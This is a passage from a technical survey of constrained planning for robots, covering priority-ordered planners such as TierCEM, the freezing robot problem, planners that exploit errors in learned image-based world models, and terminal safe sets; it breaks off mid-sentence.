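Roldan Sanchez and colleagues first tested TierCEM on a point moving in a plane, with exact dynamics and exact margins. A forbidden disc covered the full width of the lane to the goal, so the point had to leave the lane or cross the disc. Every planner drew 1,200 candidates in each of 10 rounds, planned 8 steps ahead and executed 4 actions before replanning. TierCEM ranked progress first, and they tested it with both orders of the other two constraints.

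The table counts runs out of 20. "Higher" and "lower" refer to whichever of the disc and the lane had higher or lower priority.

| Planner | Disc above lane: reached goal | Broke higher | Broke lower | Lane above disc: reached goal | Broke higher | Broke lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| CCE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One shared penalty weight | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 | 11 | 20 |
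| Separate weights, 25 to 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

CCE broke no constraints but never reached the goal. The shared penalty doesn't depend on the priority order, so its results were similar under both orders. The point crossed the disc in all 20 runs and left the lane in 11 or 12. None of the shared weights the team tried solved this. With weights from 0.05 to 2, the point crossed the disc in every run, and with a weight of 5, it reached the goal only twice.

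Giving each constraint its own weight worked as well as TierCEM once the team had found a good ratio between the weights. At 5 to 1, the planner meant to prioritize staying in the lane left it in 6 of 20 runs, and at 2.5 to 1, it did so in 15 of 20. TierCEM needs no such ratio, but its search settings mattered just as much. When the initial variance of the samples was 0.75 instead of 1, TierCEM reached the goal in two of five runs with the disc constraint ranked first and in none with the lane constraint first. With the same lower variance and twice as many samples, it had no successful runs.

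Perhaps more samples hurt because a plan passes the progress check if it gets even slightly closer to the goal. A larger batch is more likely to contain a plan that makes a little progress without violating any constraint, in which case the planner never has to relax one. These failed runs violated neither the lane nor the disc constraint, which fits this explanation.

TierCEM also failed in some runs on harder layouts, even with the best settings. In a narrower lane, with the disc constraint ranked first, it reached the goal in only 2 of 10 runs, even though it left the lane in every run. With two overlapping discs, it reached the goal in 8 of 10 runs and violated its top-ranked constraint in 2.

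### When standing still counts as safe

CCE failed in the navigation task because the point could always stop. Its action was a velocity, so an action of zero kept it in place, inside the lane and outside the disc. The planner therefore always had a feasible plan and never used its fallback. It used reward only to rank the feasible plans, none of which led past the disc. TierCEM stalled in the same way in all 10 runs on each of four layouts when progress was ranked last.

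Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) quotes the original definition, in which a planner in a complex environment "decides that all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot freezes or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. The paper argues that the problem begins well before a robot stops completely, for example when an autonomous car creeps across an intersection.

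A vehicle with momentum can't simply stop. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues repeated the task with a body whose action was an acceleration of at most $A = 1.2$. From speed $s$, it needs a distance of

$$E(s) = \frac{s^2}{2A}$$

to stop. They ranked the disc above the lane, left out progress, and started the body 1.6 units from the disc. At a speed of 1.4, it needs 0.82 units to stop, and it went round the disc, leaving the lane. At a speed of 2, it needs 1.67 units, and it clipped the disc even though the disc had the highest priority. It still reached the goal in most runs, because no available plan kept it inside both limits and the planner had to relax one.

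Once a collision is unavoidable, the planner's choice depends on how violation is measured. A margin based on distance favours the plan that goes least far into the obstacle, regardless of speed. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) suggests measuring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that can't avoid the collision at least slows down as much as possible. In the paper's rulebooks, which specify the behaviour of nuTonomy's self-driving cars, each rule scores how badly an outcome breaks it. The car chooses the least bad outcome, so no plan is ruled out as infeasible.

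Even if a vehicle can stop, it may be in an unsafe place to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of intersections and other cars had to swerve around them. A planner that checks only for collisions caused by the vehicle's own movement would count a car stopped there as safe.

### Pushing a block with exact and learned models

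The second test was pushing a T-shaped block, with a lane for the pusher and a forbidden disc across that lane. The team ran it first with exact simulator states and then with the DINO-WM world model. With the world model, one small network estimated the probability of a violation from each predicted embedding, and another estimated the block's distance to the goal, with an average error of 6.2 pixels. The table gives averages over 20 runs. Violations are percentages of steps, and "distance" is the block's final distance from the goal in pixels.

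| Planner | Exact: disc | Exact: lane | Exact: distance | Learned: disc | Learned: lane | Learned: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TierCEM, disc above lane | 0.5 | 64.8 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 66.4 | 58.0 |
| TierCEM, lane above disc | 44.0 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 54.3 | 3.2 | 45.3 |
| CCE | 0.4 | 0.2 | 21.3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 105.1 |
| Shared weight | 19.5 | 15.3 | 17.3 | 34.8 | 19.9 | 21.6 |
| 25 to 1, disc above lane | 1.2 | 71.7 | 15.0 | 12.0 | 79.2 | 46.5 |
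| 25 to 1, lane above disc | 29.9 | 11.7 | 18.1 | 47.4 | 26.4 | 14.9 |

With exact states, CCE was the best planner. It moved the block as close to the goal as TierCEM did and violated almost no constraints, so the lane violations in 65% of TierCEM's steps were unnecessary. TierCEM relaxes a constraint when no candidate in the current batch can meet it, even though a plan outside the batch might. Ranking progress first may also contribute to the violations. If the pusher must first move around the block, a plan that only does this brings the block no closer to the goal and fails the progress check.

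CCE lost its advantage when the goal was farther away. At the greatest distance, it left the block an average of 88 pixels short of the goal, compared with 31 for TierCEM. Both planners touched the disc in about 3% of steps.

With the learned model, TierCEM still mainly broke the lower-priority constraint, but it violated the disc constraint on 10.4% of steps, up from 0.5%. The standard deviation was 17.4 percentage points, so some runs were much worse than others. Model errors may not explain all of the rise, because the planner also drew 300 candidates per round instead of 1,200.

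Like S-RS on the acrobot, TierCEM tends to choose plans close to a limit, where a small model error can cause a violation. In the pallet example, D ranks above E because D leaves the lane by less, and E's extra clearance from the pallet does not affect the ranking. The constraint check was also loose, accepting any plan whose predicted probability of a violation stayed below 50% at every step.

A smaller navigation test examined errors in the constraint separately from errors in the dynamics. When the team added noise to the margins, or trained the constraint network on only half of the area, the point broke no constraints but never reached the goal. When the planner's dynamics had the speed wrong by 80%, the point reached the goal but broke constraints in three of five runs. Errors in a learned constraint don't always make the planner more cautious, though, and the classifier in RCE is one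 example.

Priorities matter only if the constraints conflict. In another version of the pushing task, the pusher could finish while satisfying both constraints. Reversing the priority order changed the violation rates by at most about one percentage point, and a filter with no priorities did equally well.

### Priorities or weights?

Weights preserve the priority order only if the largest possible gain on a lower-priority constraint can't outweigh a violation of a higher-priority one. Weights that meet this condition on short routes may not meet it on long ones. Suppose avoiding kerbs has priority over staying off lawns, and the planner adds a penalty of 20 for climbing a kerb and 1 for each metre driven on a lawn. The robot avoids the kerb if the alternative route crosses 10 metres of lawn, but climbs it if the alternative crosses 30.

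*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) tested this on a simulated delivery robot that couldn't safely climb steps above 10 centimetres and was supposed to keep off lawns where possible. A pretrained network proposed 16 paths at a time. The method adjusted each path to reduce lawn driving without increasing the risk from steps, then filtered the paths in order of priority. Over 60 routes, the robot reached the door 56 times on average and drove 2.6 metres on grass per route. The best weighted versions succeeded about 50 times and drove more than 6 metres on grass. Journeys were longer with the priority method, averaging 37 metres instead of about 27.

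On robot-arm tasks, where the size of the violations varied less, a tuned weight did as well as the priority order. This fits the navigation results of Roldan Sanchez and colleagues, where every run had the same layout and one ratio worked for all of them. But in their two pushing tasks, the ratio that best protected the top constraint was 25 to 1 in one and 5 to 1 in the other.

MPPI can't use a priority order directly, because it needs a single number to weight each candidate. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) rounds each violation to one of a fixed number of levels and packs the levels into one number, with the most important rule in the leading digits. With two rules and 16 levels each, the score is $16v_1 + v_2$. Since $v_2$ can't exceed 15, one level of the first rule always outweighs the second. The 16 and 1 are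 still weights, but rounding limits the range of each violation, so the order holds in every scenario. However, the planner can no longer distinguish between violations that round to the same level.

### Where progress belongs in the order

When progress ranks first, the planner may choose a plan that it predicts will violate a lower-ranked constraint. This is why the point drove through the forbidden disc in all 20 runs: the planner predicted the violation, but its user had ranked the disc last. This ranking suits limits that a robot can break with little harm when stopping would be worse, such as a lane marking beside a broken-down car or a strip of lawn on the way to a door. It is a poor choice for limits that protect people.

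A system that ranks safety first and progress last may never finish its task. That is acceptable when a pause is harmless and someone can step in, as with a robot arm beside a worker or a warehouse cart waiting for a pedestrian. Censi and colleagues rank human safety first and progress last in their autonomous taxi example, and estimate that fully covering local driving rules would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups.

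Progress can also rank in the middle. For overtaking a parked car, Censi and colleagues rank getting past the blockage above both lane keeping and the preferred clearance. In the pallet example, the order would be obstacle, progress, lane. The cart would leave its lane to get past the pallet, but if no sampled plan could both miss the pallet and make progress, it would give up progress rather than hit the pallet. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues tested progress only in first and last place, so how well a middle rank works in TierCEM is unknown. Another option, from Jia and How, is to drop candidates that stand still before applying any filter.

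None of these priority orders helps if the problem lies beyond the planning horizon. In three of the 180 delivery runs by Jia and How, the robot entered an area that looked good on every priority but was a dead end, because the only way out was a kerb it couldn't climb. The robot has to plan further ahead to avoid such a dead end, and it needs a recovery mode or another controller to get out of one.

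## Plans that succeed only in the model: search against image-based world models

A constraint check tests predicted states, so a wrong prediction can let an unsafe plan pass. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues saw this when TierCEM planned with a learned world model. It happens partly because prediction errors grow along a plan, and partly because the search compares many plans and tends to pick one whose predicted outcome is too favorable.

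### How a small error grows

The bound that Terver and colleagues give for the error after $H$ steps follows from a short argument. Let $E_k$ be the distance between the predicted state and the real one after $k$ steps of the same action sequence. Both start from the observed state, so $E_0 = 0$. Suppose a single prediction is never off by more than $e$, and one step of the model stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$. At the next step, the model starts from a state that is already wrong by $E_k$, stretches that error to at most $L E_k$, and adds a new error of at most $e$:

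$$E_{k+1} \le L\,E_k + e .$$

Applying this $H$ times gives

$$E_H \le e\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1} \qquad (L \neq 1).$$

For $e = 0.01$, $L = 1.1$ and $H = 20$, the bound is 0.57. If the unit is metres, an error of one centimetre per step can grow to 57 centimetres by the end of the plan. With $L = 1$, the errors simply add up to 20 centimetres. With $L = 0.9$, old errors shrink at each step, and the total stays below 10 centimetres however long the plan is.

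Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of the bound that also covers random dynamics. They show that $L$ can be the smaller of the model's sensitivity and the real system's. The bound is tight for deterministic linear systems, so it can't be improved in general.

A planner could use the bound to set a safety margin that widens along the plan. In the example, it would keep predicted states at least 6 centimetres from any obstacle at step 5, 16 centimetres at step 10 and 57 centimetres at step 20. Under the stated assumptions it would miss no violations, but the margin might prevent it from ever getting through a doorway.

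The assumptions are the weak point. The limit $e$ has to hold for every state and action the planner might consider, while a test on recorded data gives only an average over that data. $L$ can also be very large where objects touch, since a ball that just clears a rim and one that just clips it end up in very different places. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) report in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that predicted and real paths can diverge quickly after a contact even when the single-step error is small.

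### How the search selects for errors

Suppose a planner draws 1,000 candidate plans in a crowded room, and 900 of them are actually unsafe. The constraint check misses 2% of the unsafe plans, so 18 of them pass, along with 95 of the 100 safe plans. Even with a 2% miss rate, 18 of the 113 plans that pass, or 16%, are unsafe.

The planner then picks the plan with the highest predicted return, and unsafe plans are often shortcuts. Suppose the predicted returns of the safe and unsafe plans that pass follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the two averages are equal, the planner picks an unsafe plan 16% of the time. If the average for unsafe plans is one standard deviation higher, it picks one about 69% of the time, and if it is two standard deviations higher, about 98%.

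With the same rates, each random candidate has a 1.8% chance of being a missed violation and a 9.5% chance of being a safe plan that passes. The number of samples $N$ therefore matters in both directions:

| $N$ | At least one safe plan passes | At least one missed violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63% | 17% |
| 30 | 95% | 42% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 84% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 99.6% |

Going from 10 samples to 30 helps because the planner then usually has a safe plan to choose from. Beyond 30, extra samples mostly add plans whose violations the model misses, and if unsafe shortcuts earn higher reward, more search makes the chosen plan less safe.

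These figures assume that errors are independent, but similar plans tend to share errors. For random shooting, this lowers the chance of finding a missed violation. For CEM, that chance may be higher than the table suggests, because once a missed violation is among the elites, the next round draws more plans near it, where the model is probably wrong in the same way.

The same selection inflates predicted returns. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse: the best of many noisy estimates is usually an overestimate. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, apply it to planning. If all candidates are about equally good and the model's errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the winner looks better than it is by roughly

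$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

That is about $3.0\sigma$ for 100 candidates and $4.3\sigma$ for the 9,000 in a typical CEM search. It grows slowly with $N$, so reducing $\sigma$ helps far more than reducing $N$.

### A reactor over its limit, a ball through its cup

Researchers had seen plans succeed only in the model well before image-based world models became common. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) planned for a simulated chemical reactor with three valves, aiming to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles per hour while keeping the pressure below 3,000 kPa, where the plant shuts down. (The paper's main text gives 300 kPa, apparently a misprint, since the appendix gives 3,000.) They trained a recurrent network on about half a million steps of ordinary operation, then optimised a 30-hour plan with 10,000 rounds of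 gradient descent.

The resulting plan moved the valves abruptly. When the team applied it to the simulated reactor, the reactor departed from the predicted path and its pressure exceeded the limit. This is an actual constraint violation, unlike most of the evidence in this area. But the planner had no separate constraint check, and its objective rewarded staying near a target of 2,850 kPa, only 5% below the limit.

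To fix this, the team penalised unfamiliar plans using a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from recorded data. Such a network changes unfamiliar inputs much more than familiar ones, so the team subtracted the size of the change from the predicted return. With this penalty, the predicted and real paths stayed close, and the reactor reached its targets in about ten hours. On the half-cheetah, the penalty raised CEM's average return from 10,955 to 12,967, although the results varied by about 3,000 either way. Gradient descent, which had failed completely without the penalty, reached 12,796. The penalty also discouraged exploration, and learning stalled after about ten episodes.

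A more efficient optimiser is not always more likely to find plans that succeed only in the model, although Boney and colleagues expected it to be. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), every planner overestimated its return by about the same amount, and there was no evidence that adding a gradient-based optimiser to MPPI exploited the model more than sampling did.

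Ibarz and colleagues call the problem model exploitation. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, tested ensembles of five networks on simulated systems and concluded that they are "not sufficient to prevent model exploitation", even though a plan would have to exploit errors in several models at once. In one task, the agent has to swing a ball into a cup from which it hangs by a string. The planner tried to pass the ball through the bottom of the cup. The model predicted collisions properly when the team replayed ordinary action sequences, but the search found a sequence for which it predicted no collision. For a humanoid, the planner found actions that made the body float in mid-air.

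These ensembles averaged the predicted reward over the networks, so the result doesn't directly test a worst-case rule like RCE's. It does show that a good fit to the data doesn't prevent plans that succeed only in the model. For the ball and cup, only models with a coarse time step earned a high reward, although their prediction error was about ten times that of a finer model. Lutter and colleagues explain that the exact path after a collision hardly matters in this task, as long as the model doesn't let the ball pass through the cup.

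### More rounds, fewer goals reached

The most detailed measurements come from Tian and colleagues, who asked whether a plan found with a latent world model, which predicts image embeddings, is a real plan or an adversarial example. An adversarial example is an input optimised until a network gives the desired output, as when a classifier labels a mosaic of coloured blocks "cat". A planner similarly optimises actions until the model predicts that they reach the goal.

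Their main test used the released DINO-WM model on the Wall task, with CEM's usual 30 rounds of 300 sequences. After every round, the team executed the current plan in the simulator from the original starting state, without replanning. Over 148 problems, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and to 0.28 when they continued to 60. The predicted distance to the goal kept falling, while the real distance, measured the same way on the image the agent reached, began to rise after round 11.

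For each of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the team then counted the problems that an earlier round's plan solved but the final plan did not. In seven combinations, the loss was between 14% and 68%. JEPA-WM is Terver and colleagues' model, and Reacher is a simulated jointed arm.

| Task | World model | Lost with CEM, out of those solved in some round | Lost with MPPI, out of those solved in some round |
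|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 (52%) | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 (14%) | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| Moving a cube | LeWM | 25 of 152 (16%) | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| Reacher | LeWM | 64 of 137 (47%) | not tested |

The other six lost at most 8%, and DINO-WM with CEM lost nothing on the pushing and maze tasks.

Some of these losses may be luck, since a mediocre plan has 30 chances to succeed once. On the cube task, CEM's success fell only from 0.68 at its best round to 0.64, so new successes made up for many of the losses. The fall on the Wall task is too large for luck to explain. Its cause is model error, which Tian and colleagues measured by executing 50 candidates from single rounds and comparing predicted with real distances. On average, 85% of a predicted difference between two candidates also appeared in reality at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20, when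 the differences predicted among the elites were mostly model error.

### Bad plans look normal

A planner could discard failing plans if their predictions looked strange. Tian and colleagues tested several scores for detecting such predictions, using problems solved in an earlier round. They measured each score by the probability that it rates a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

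| Score | Wall | Moving a cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted distance to the goal | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of the other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

None of these helps much, because the search has already selected plans whose predicted end looks like the goal, and the goal looks like the training data. On the Wall task, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image is. Scores based on the actions did slightly better there, at up to 0.63, because many failing plans used unusually large actions.

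Clipping limits every sampled action to the range in the training data, though a combination of in-range actions can still cause the model to predict wrongly. On the Wall task, clipping raised the final success rate from 0.39 to 0.52 and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On the cube task, where only 3% of actions were out of range, the share of lost problems stayed at 16% and success fell slightly, from 0.64 to 0.61. In the two-room task, clipping almost eliminated the losses but lowered success from 0.77 to 0.70.

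The large actions on the Wall task came from a labelling mistake in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one unit in the stored positions. The model learned both, and so predicted position changes half as large as the real ones. When the team fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose to 0.82 and the share of lost problems fell to 5%. The most dramatic result in the study therefore depends on this mistake. It is still a useful warning, because the model's validation error was normal, yet the planner exploited the mistake in about half of the problems it had solved.

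### Reading the actions back

The repair that Tian and colleagues propose doesn't try to recognise bad plans from the predicted images alone. It compares the predicted images with the planned actions. They call it the round-trip check, and it works as follows:

1. Train a small inverse-dynamics network on recorded data to infer, from two consecutive embeddings, which actions led from one to the other.
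2. During planning, apply this network to each pair of consecutive predicted embeddings.
3. Compare the inferred actions with the planned ones and penalise the plan for any mismatch.

Each prediction of these world models covers a block of five simulator actions, and many different blocks lead to the same place. For example, moving right by 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1 ends in the same place as moving right by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The network therefore infers only the sum of the five actions. In the two-room task, it predicted this sum almost perfectly, while a network trained to infer the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

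For a plan $a$ with $K$ blocks, let $S_k$ be the sum of the planned actions in block $k$, $\hat z_k$ the predicted embedding after it, and $g$ the inverse-dynamics network. The mismatch is

$$r(a) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|g(\hat z_{k-1},\hat z_k) - S_k\big\|^2 ,$$

and the planner minimises $\hat d(a) + \lambda\, r(a)$, where $\hat d$ is the predicted distance to the goal. In every round, it rescales $\lambda$ so that the two terms vary by comparable amounts among the candidates.

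Suppose a bad plan has a predicted distance of 0.10 and a good one 0.15, so plain CEM ranks the bad plan first. If their mismatches are 0.30 and 0.05 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 0.25 and 0.175, and the good plan ranks first. The penalty corrects the ranking whenever the difference in penalty between the two plans exceeds the bad plan's advantage in predicted distance, even if the penalty doesn't reliably identify bad plans.

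On the Wall task, the check raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 0.39 to 0.76 and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 10%, without retraining the world model or correcting the labels. Stopping CEM at its best round would have given 0.56, and an ensemble penalty based on disagreement among five predictors gave 0.61. The check also raised the success rate from 0.64 to 0.79 on the cube task, and from 0.56 to 0.94 for MPPI with JEPA-WM on the Wall task. It added between 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time.

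However, the check brought no significant gain where the planner lost few problems without it, and it sometimes seemed to hurt. With JEPA-WM on the pushing task, success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues recommend running the round-by-round test on about 50 problems first and adding the check only if the planner loses many of them.

### From missed goals to missed violations

Tian and colleagues measured failure to reach a goal, not constraint violations, and their planners had no constraint check. The claim that a longer search would also produce more missed violations is therefore an inference.

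A constraint check uses the same predicted states as the goal measure, so a model that mistakenly predicts the agent will be in the right room can also mistakenly predict that it will be outside a forbidden area. In one of the Wall examples, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but the agent ended on the wrong side of the wall.

The inference is weaker where breaking the constraint brings no advantage. The search minimises the predicted distance to the goal but only has to satisfy the constraint, so if the forbidden area lies far from any good route, the model's errors about it are no more common among the best-ranked plans than among the rest. In the earlier example, the chance of an unsafe plan is then 16%, compared with near certainty when breaking the constraint helps. An experiment that ran constrained CEM, executed a plan after every round, and counted violations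 instead of missed goals would settle the question.

More search can also help. Jia and colleagues took problems with a known solution and checked whether the world model ranked that solution above everything CEM had tried. They attributed the failure to the search if it did, and to the model's scoring if it didn't. On the official pushing problems, DINO-WM ranked the known solution higher in 29 of 34 failures, and a search four times larger raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that a better planner succeeded more often with the same models in all nine settings tested.

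Jia and colleagues found the opposite on robot-arm tasks in Metaworld, where the model never ranked the known solution above all of CEM's candidates. With DINO-WM, the larger search lowered the predicted distance on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. The distance to the goal separated successes from failures well when measured on the images the arm actually reached, scoring 0.94 on the scale used above, but it scored 0.54 when measured on predicted images.

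The two teams seem to disagree about the Wall task. Jia and colleagues blame the search, because in 19 of CEM's 25 failures the model scored a known path through the door better than CEM's plan. Both teams can be right, since the known path may score better than both the early plan that worked and the later plan that failed. The teams may also have used different trained versions of DINO-WM. The cause of failure depends on the model as much as on the task. When Jia and colleagues reduced the precision of the DINO-WM predictor for the pushing task to 4 bits per number, the share of failures due to scoring rose from 22% to 91%.

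### Gaps in the training data

A model is least reliable where it has no training data, and a log from careful operation contains few examples of the crashes that the constraint check must catch. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a simulated car had to avoid two areas, and the training images never showed it inside one of them. When the world model predicted the outcome of a plan that entered this area, the predicted images showed the car back outside it in a safe place, so a constraint check on those images would pass the plan.

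Familiarity has to be judged from the predicted state together with the action that led to it, because the false image looks familiar on its own. In a test where the model had seen only safe driving, a filter that judged predicted states alone recognised 56% of the unsafe states, while one that judged states together with actions recognised 87%. A filter based on disagreement within an ensemble recognised 95%.

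Another test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a filter, in 30% with a filter that relied on the model's predictions, and in 20% with one that also treated uncertain predictions as unsafe. With this added caution, the share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%. Some failures remained even though the training data included both safe and unsafe runs.

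The direct remedy is more varied data. Ibarz and colleagues found that planning with a learned model works well when the log covers a particularly broad range of states and actions. Without such a log, they suggest collecting new data wherever the planner exploits the model and then retraining. For a safety limit, this means the model may not be able to predict a given kind of violation until one has happened, unless the data come from a simulator or old accidents.

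Even complete data can't help if the embedding omits the information needed to tell safe states from unsafe ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can have the same embedding, so a check has to accept both or reject both. A check strict enough to reject nearly every unsafe state also rejects many safe ones. Of the three designs the paper compares, a separate encoder trained for safety rejected the fewest safe actions.

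### When replanning comes too late

Replanning limits how far errors can grow, but it doesn't remove the selection effect, because the next search uses the same flawed model. Replanning can even worsen the effect. Boney and colleagues note that a planner that starts each search from its previous plan is in effect running one long search.

Replanning still usually helps in reaching goals. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), planning only once succeeded less often than replanning in every comparison where each search was the same size. Part of replanning's benefit comes from the extra search it does. When total search was equal, planning once solved 70 of 144 pushing problems, compared with 52 for replanning.

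Tian and colleagues' results show why success with replanning is a poor measure of safety. Under the standard procedure for the Wall task, which stops each search after 10 rounds, the first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan raised the total to 88%. A failed first plan only delayed the agent. If every such failure had been a collision, 46% of the runs would have ended before the second plan.

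Replanning can prevent a collision only if the planner observes the model's error while there is still room to stop. Suppose a cart moves at 2 metres per second and, according to its model, can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It would then need 1 metre to stop, so the planner starts braking 1.1 metres before a shelf. But the floor is wet, and the cart brakes at half the predicted rate. After 0.1 seconds, it observes that it is still moving at 1.9 metres per second, with 0.9 metres left and 1.8 metres needed to stop. Even if it replans at every step with a perfect model from then on, it will hit the shelf at about 1.3 metres per second. If it had tested its brakes 3 metres from the shelf, it would have discovered the error early enough to stop.

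An agent can use such observations to become more careful before it gets close to a limit. The method in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares each new camera image with the model's prediction and, when the two differ, widens the safety margin by an amount set by a calibrated error bound. In the paper's simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Ensemble disagreement stayed low until the collision, because the networks all made the same wrong prediction. The observed error rose as soon as the car entered the zone, and a safety filter based on that error steered the car away from the obstacle.

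In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. A filter that relied on its world model alone intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the one that tracked prediction errors pulled the arm back earlier. Cao and Bansal describe their method as reactive and say it has no formal safety guarantee. It can respond only after at least one wrong prediction, so it would give no warning if the slippery zone began right in front of the obstacle.

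## Staying safe after the planning horizon ends: terminal safe sets and barrier functions

A constraint check covers only the steps in the plan, so a plan can pass when a crash is already certain, even if the model is perfect. Suppose a vehicle drives towards a wall at $v = 1.5$ metres per second and can brake at no more than $b = 3$ metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

$$\frac{v}{b} = 0.5 \text{ seconds} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{v^2}{2b} = 0.375 \text{ metres}.$$

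A vehicle is 0.35 metres from a wall, and its planner predicts 0.2 seconds ahead. At constant speed the vehicle covers 0.3 metres in that time, so the planner predicts no collision and accepts the plan. But even if the vehicle brakes as hard as it can now, it will hit the wall at about 0.4 metres per second.

Replanning reveals the problem too late. Once the wall is less than 0.3 metres away, continuing at full speed fails the check, but hard braking still passes because a braking vehicle covers only 0.24 metres in 0.2 seconds. The planner therefore keeps finding plans that pass the check for a while after a collision has become unavoidable.

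A horizon of 0.5 seconds would cover the whole braking manoeuvre, but stopping time grows with speed. A longer horizon also gives prediction errors more time to grow and makes good sequences harder to find at random. The two remedies below keep the horizon short and add a test of whether the vehicle can stay safe after it ends.

### Ending every plan in a safe set

One remedy is to require every plan to end in a terminal safe set, a set of states from which a known backup controller can keep the system within its limits forever. For the vehicle, the set could contain every state in which it is stopped in front of the wall, and the backup controller could simply keep the brakes on. At 1.5 metres per second and 0.35 metres from the wall, no plan can stop the vehicle in time, so a planner with this rule would have braked earlier.

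If the terminal safe set includes only standstill, a planner with a 0.2-second horizon must keep the vehicle at or below 0.6 metres per second so that it can stop within the plan. If the set includes every state with enough room to brake, even a one-step plan is sufficient, but defining this larger set requires knowing how well the vehicle brakes.

A sampling planner could apply the rule by discarding every candidate that ends outside the set. But very few random sequences end at a standstill, so the planner would probably work better if it drew only the first few actions at random and let the backup controller complete each candidate.

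### Enclosing every state the system might reach

With a learned model, the planner also has to allow for prediction errors on the way to the terminal set. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that does this with a provable guarantee, and *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), by the same group, extends it. Their planner uses a numerical solver instead of random samples, but the safety test doesn't depend on how the planner finds its plans.

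The method splits the dynamics into a known part and an unknown part:

$$s_{t+1} = f_0(s_t,a_t) + g(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $f_0$ is a rough model that an engineer supplies, such as a simplified physics formula, and $g$ is its error. A Gaussian process, the statistical model that Zwane and colleagues also used, learns $g$ from data. For each component $j$ of the state, it gives a prediction $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$. The guarantee requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error always lies within a scaled version of that deviation:

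$$|\mu_j(s,a) - g_j(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma_j(s,a).$$

No method can promise this for an arbitrary function $g$. Koller and colleagues assume that $g$ is smooth in a particular sense, with a known bound $B$ on its complexity. They can then use an existing result that gives a large enough factor:

$$\beta_n = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)},$$

where $\lambda$ describes the measurement noise and $\gamma_n$ is the most that $n$ observations could reveal about $g$.

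A plan has several steps, so the planner has to carry this uncertainty forward. It encloses all the states the system might be in after $k$ steps in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball with centre $p_k$ and a shape matrix $Q_k$. To get the next ellipsoid, it moves and stretches the current one with a linear approximation of the model. It then enlarges the result in each direction by

$$\beta\sigma + L_g\,\ell + \tfrac12 L_{\nabla}\,\ell^2,$$

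where $\ell$ is the greatest distance from the centre of the ellipsoid to its edge. The first term covers the uncertainty of the Gaussian process at the centre. The second covers how much $g$ can vary across the ellipsoid, with $L_g$ as its greatest rate of change. The third covers the curvature that the linear approximation of $f_0$ leaves out.

With a single state variable, the ellipsoid is an interval. Suppose $\beta\sigma = 0.02$, $L_g = 0.1$, and $f_0$ is linear and preserves the interval's width. The interval's half-width then grows from 0 to 0.02, 0.042 and 0.066 in the first three steps, and reaches 0.32 after ten.

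This is the same growth as in the error bound for $H$-step predictions, but with two improvements. The uncertainty $\sigma$ depends on the state and action, so the ellipsoids grow quickly only where data are scarce. The plan also consists of feedback rules instead of fixed actions. Each rule has the form

$$a = k_t + K_t(s - p_t),$$

which corrects the action when the real state $s$ differs from the predicted centre $p_t$. If feedback reduces the growth factor in the example from 1.1 to 0.6, the half-width never exceeds 0.05, however long the plan is.

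The final check is exact. If a constraint has the form $n^\top s \le c$, which describes one flat side of the allowed region, the whole ellipsoid satisfies it when

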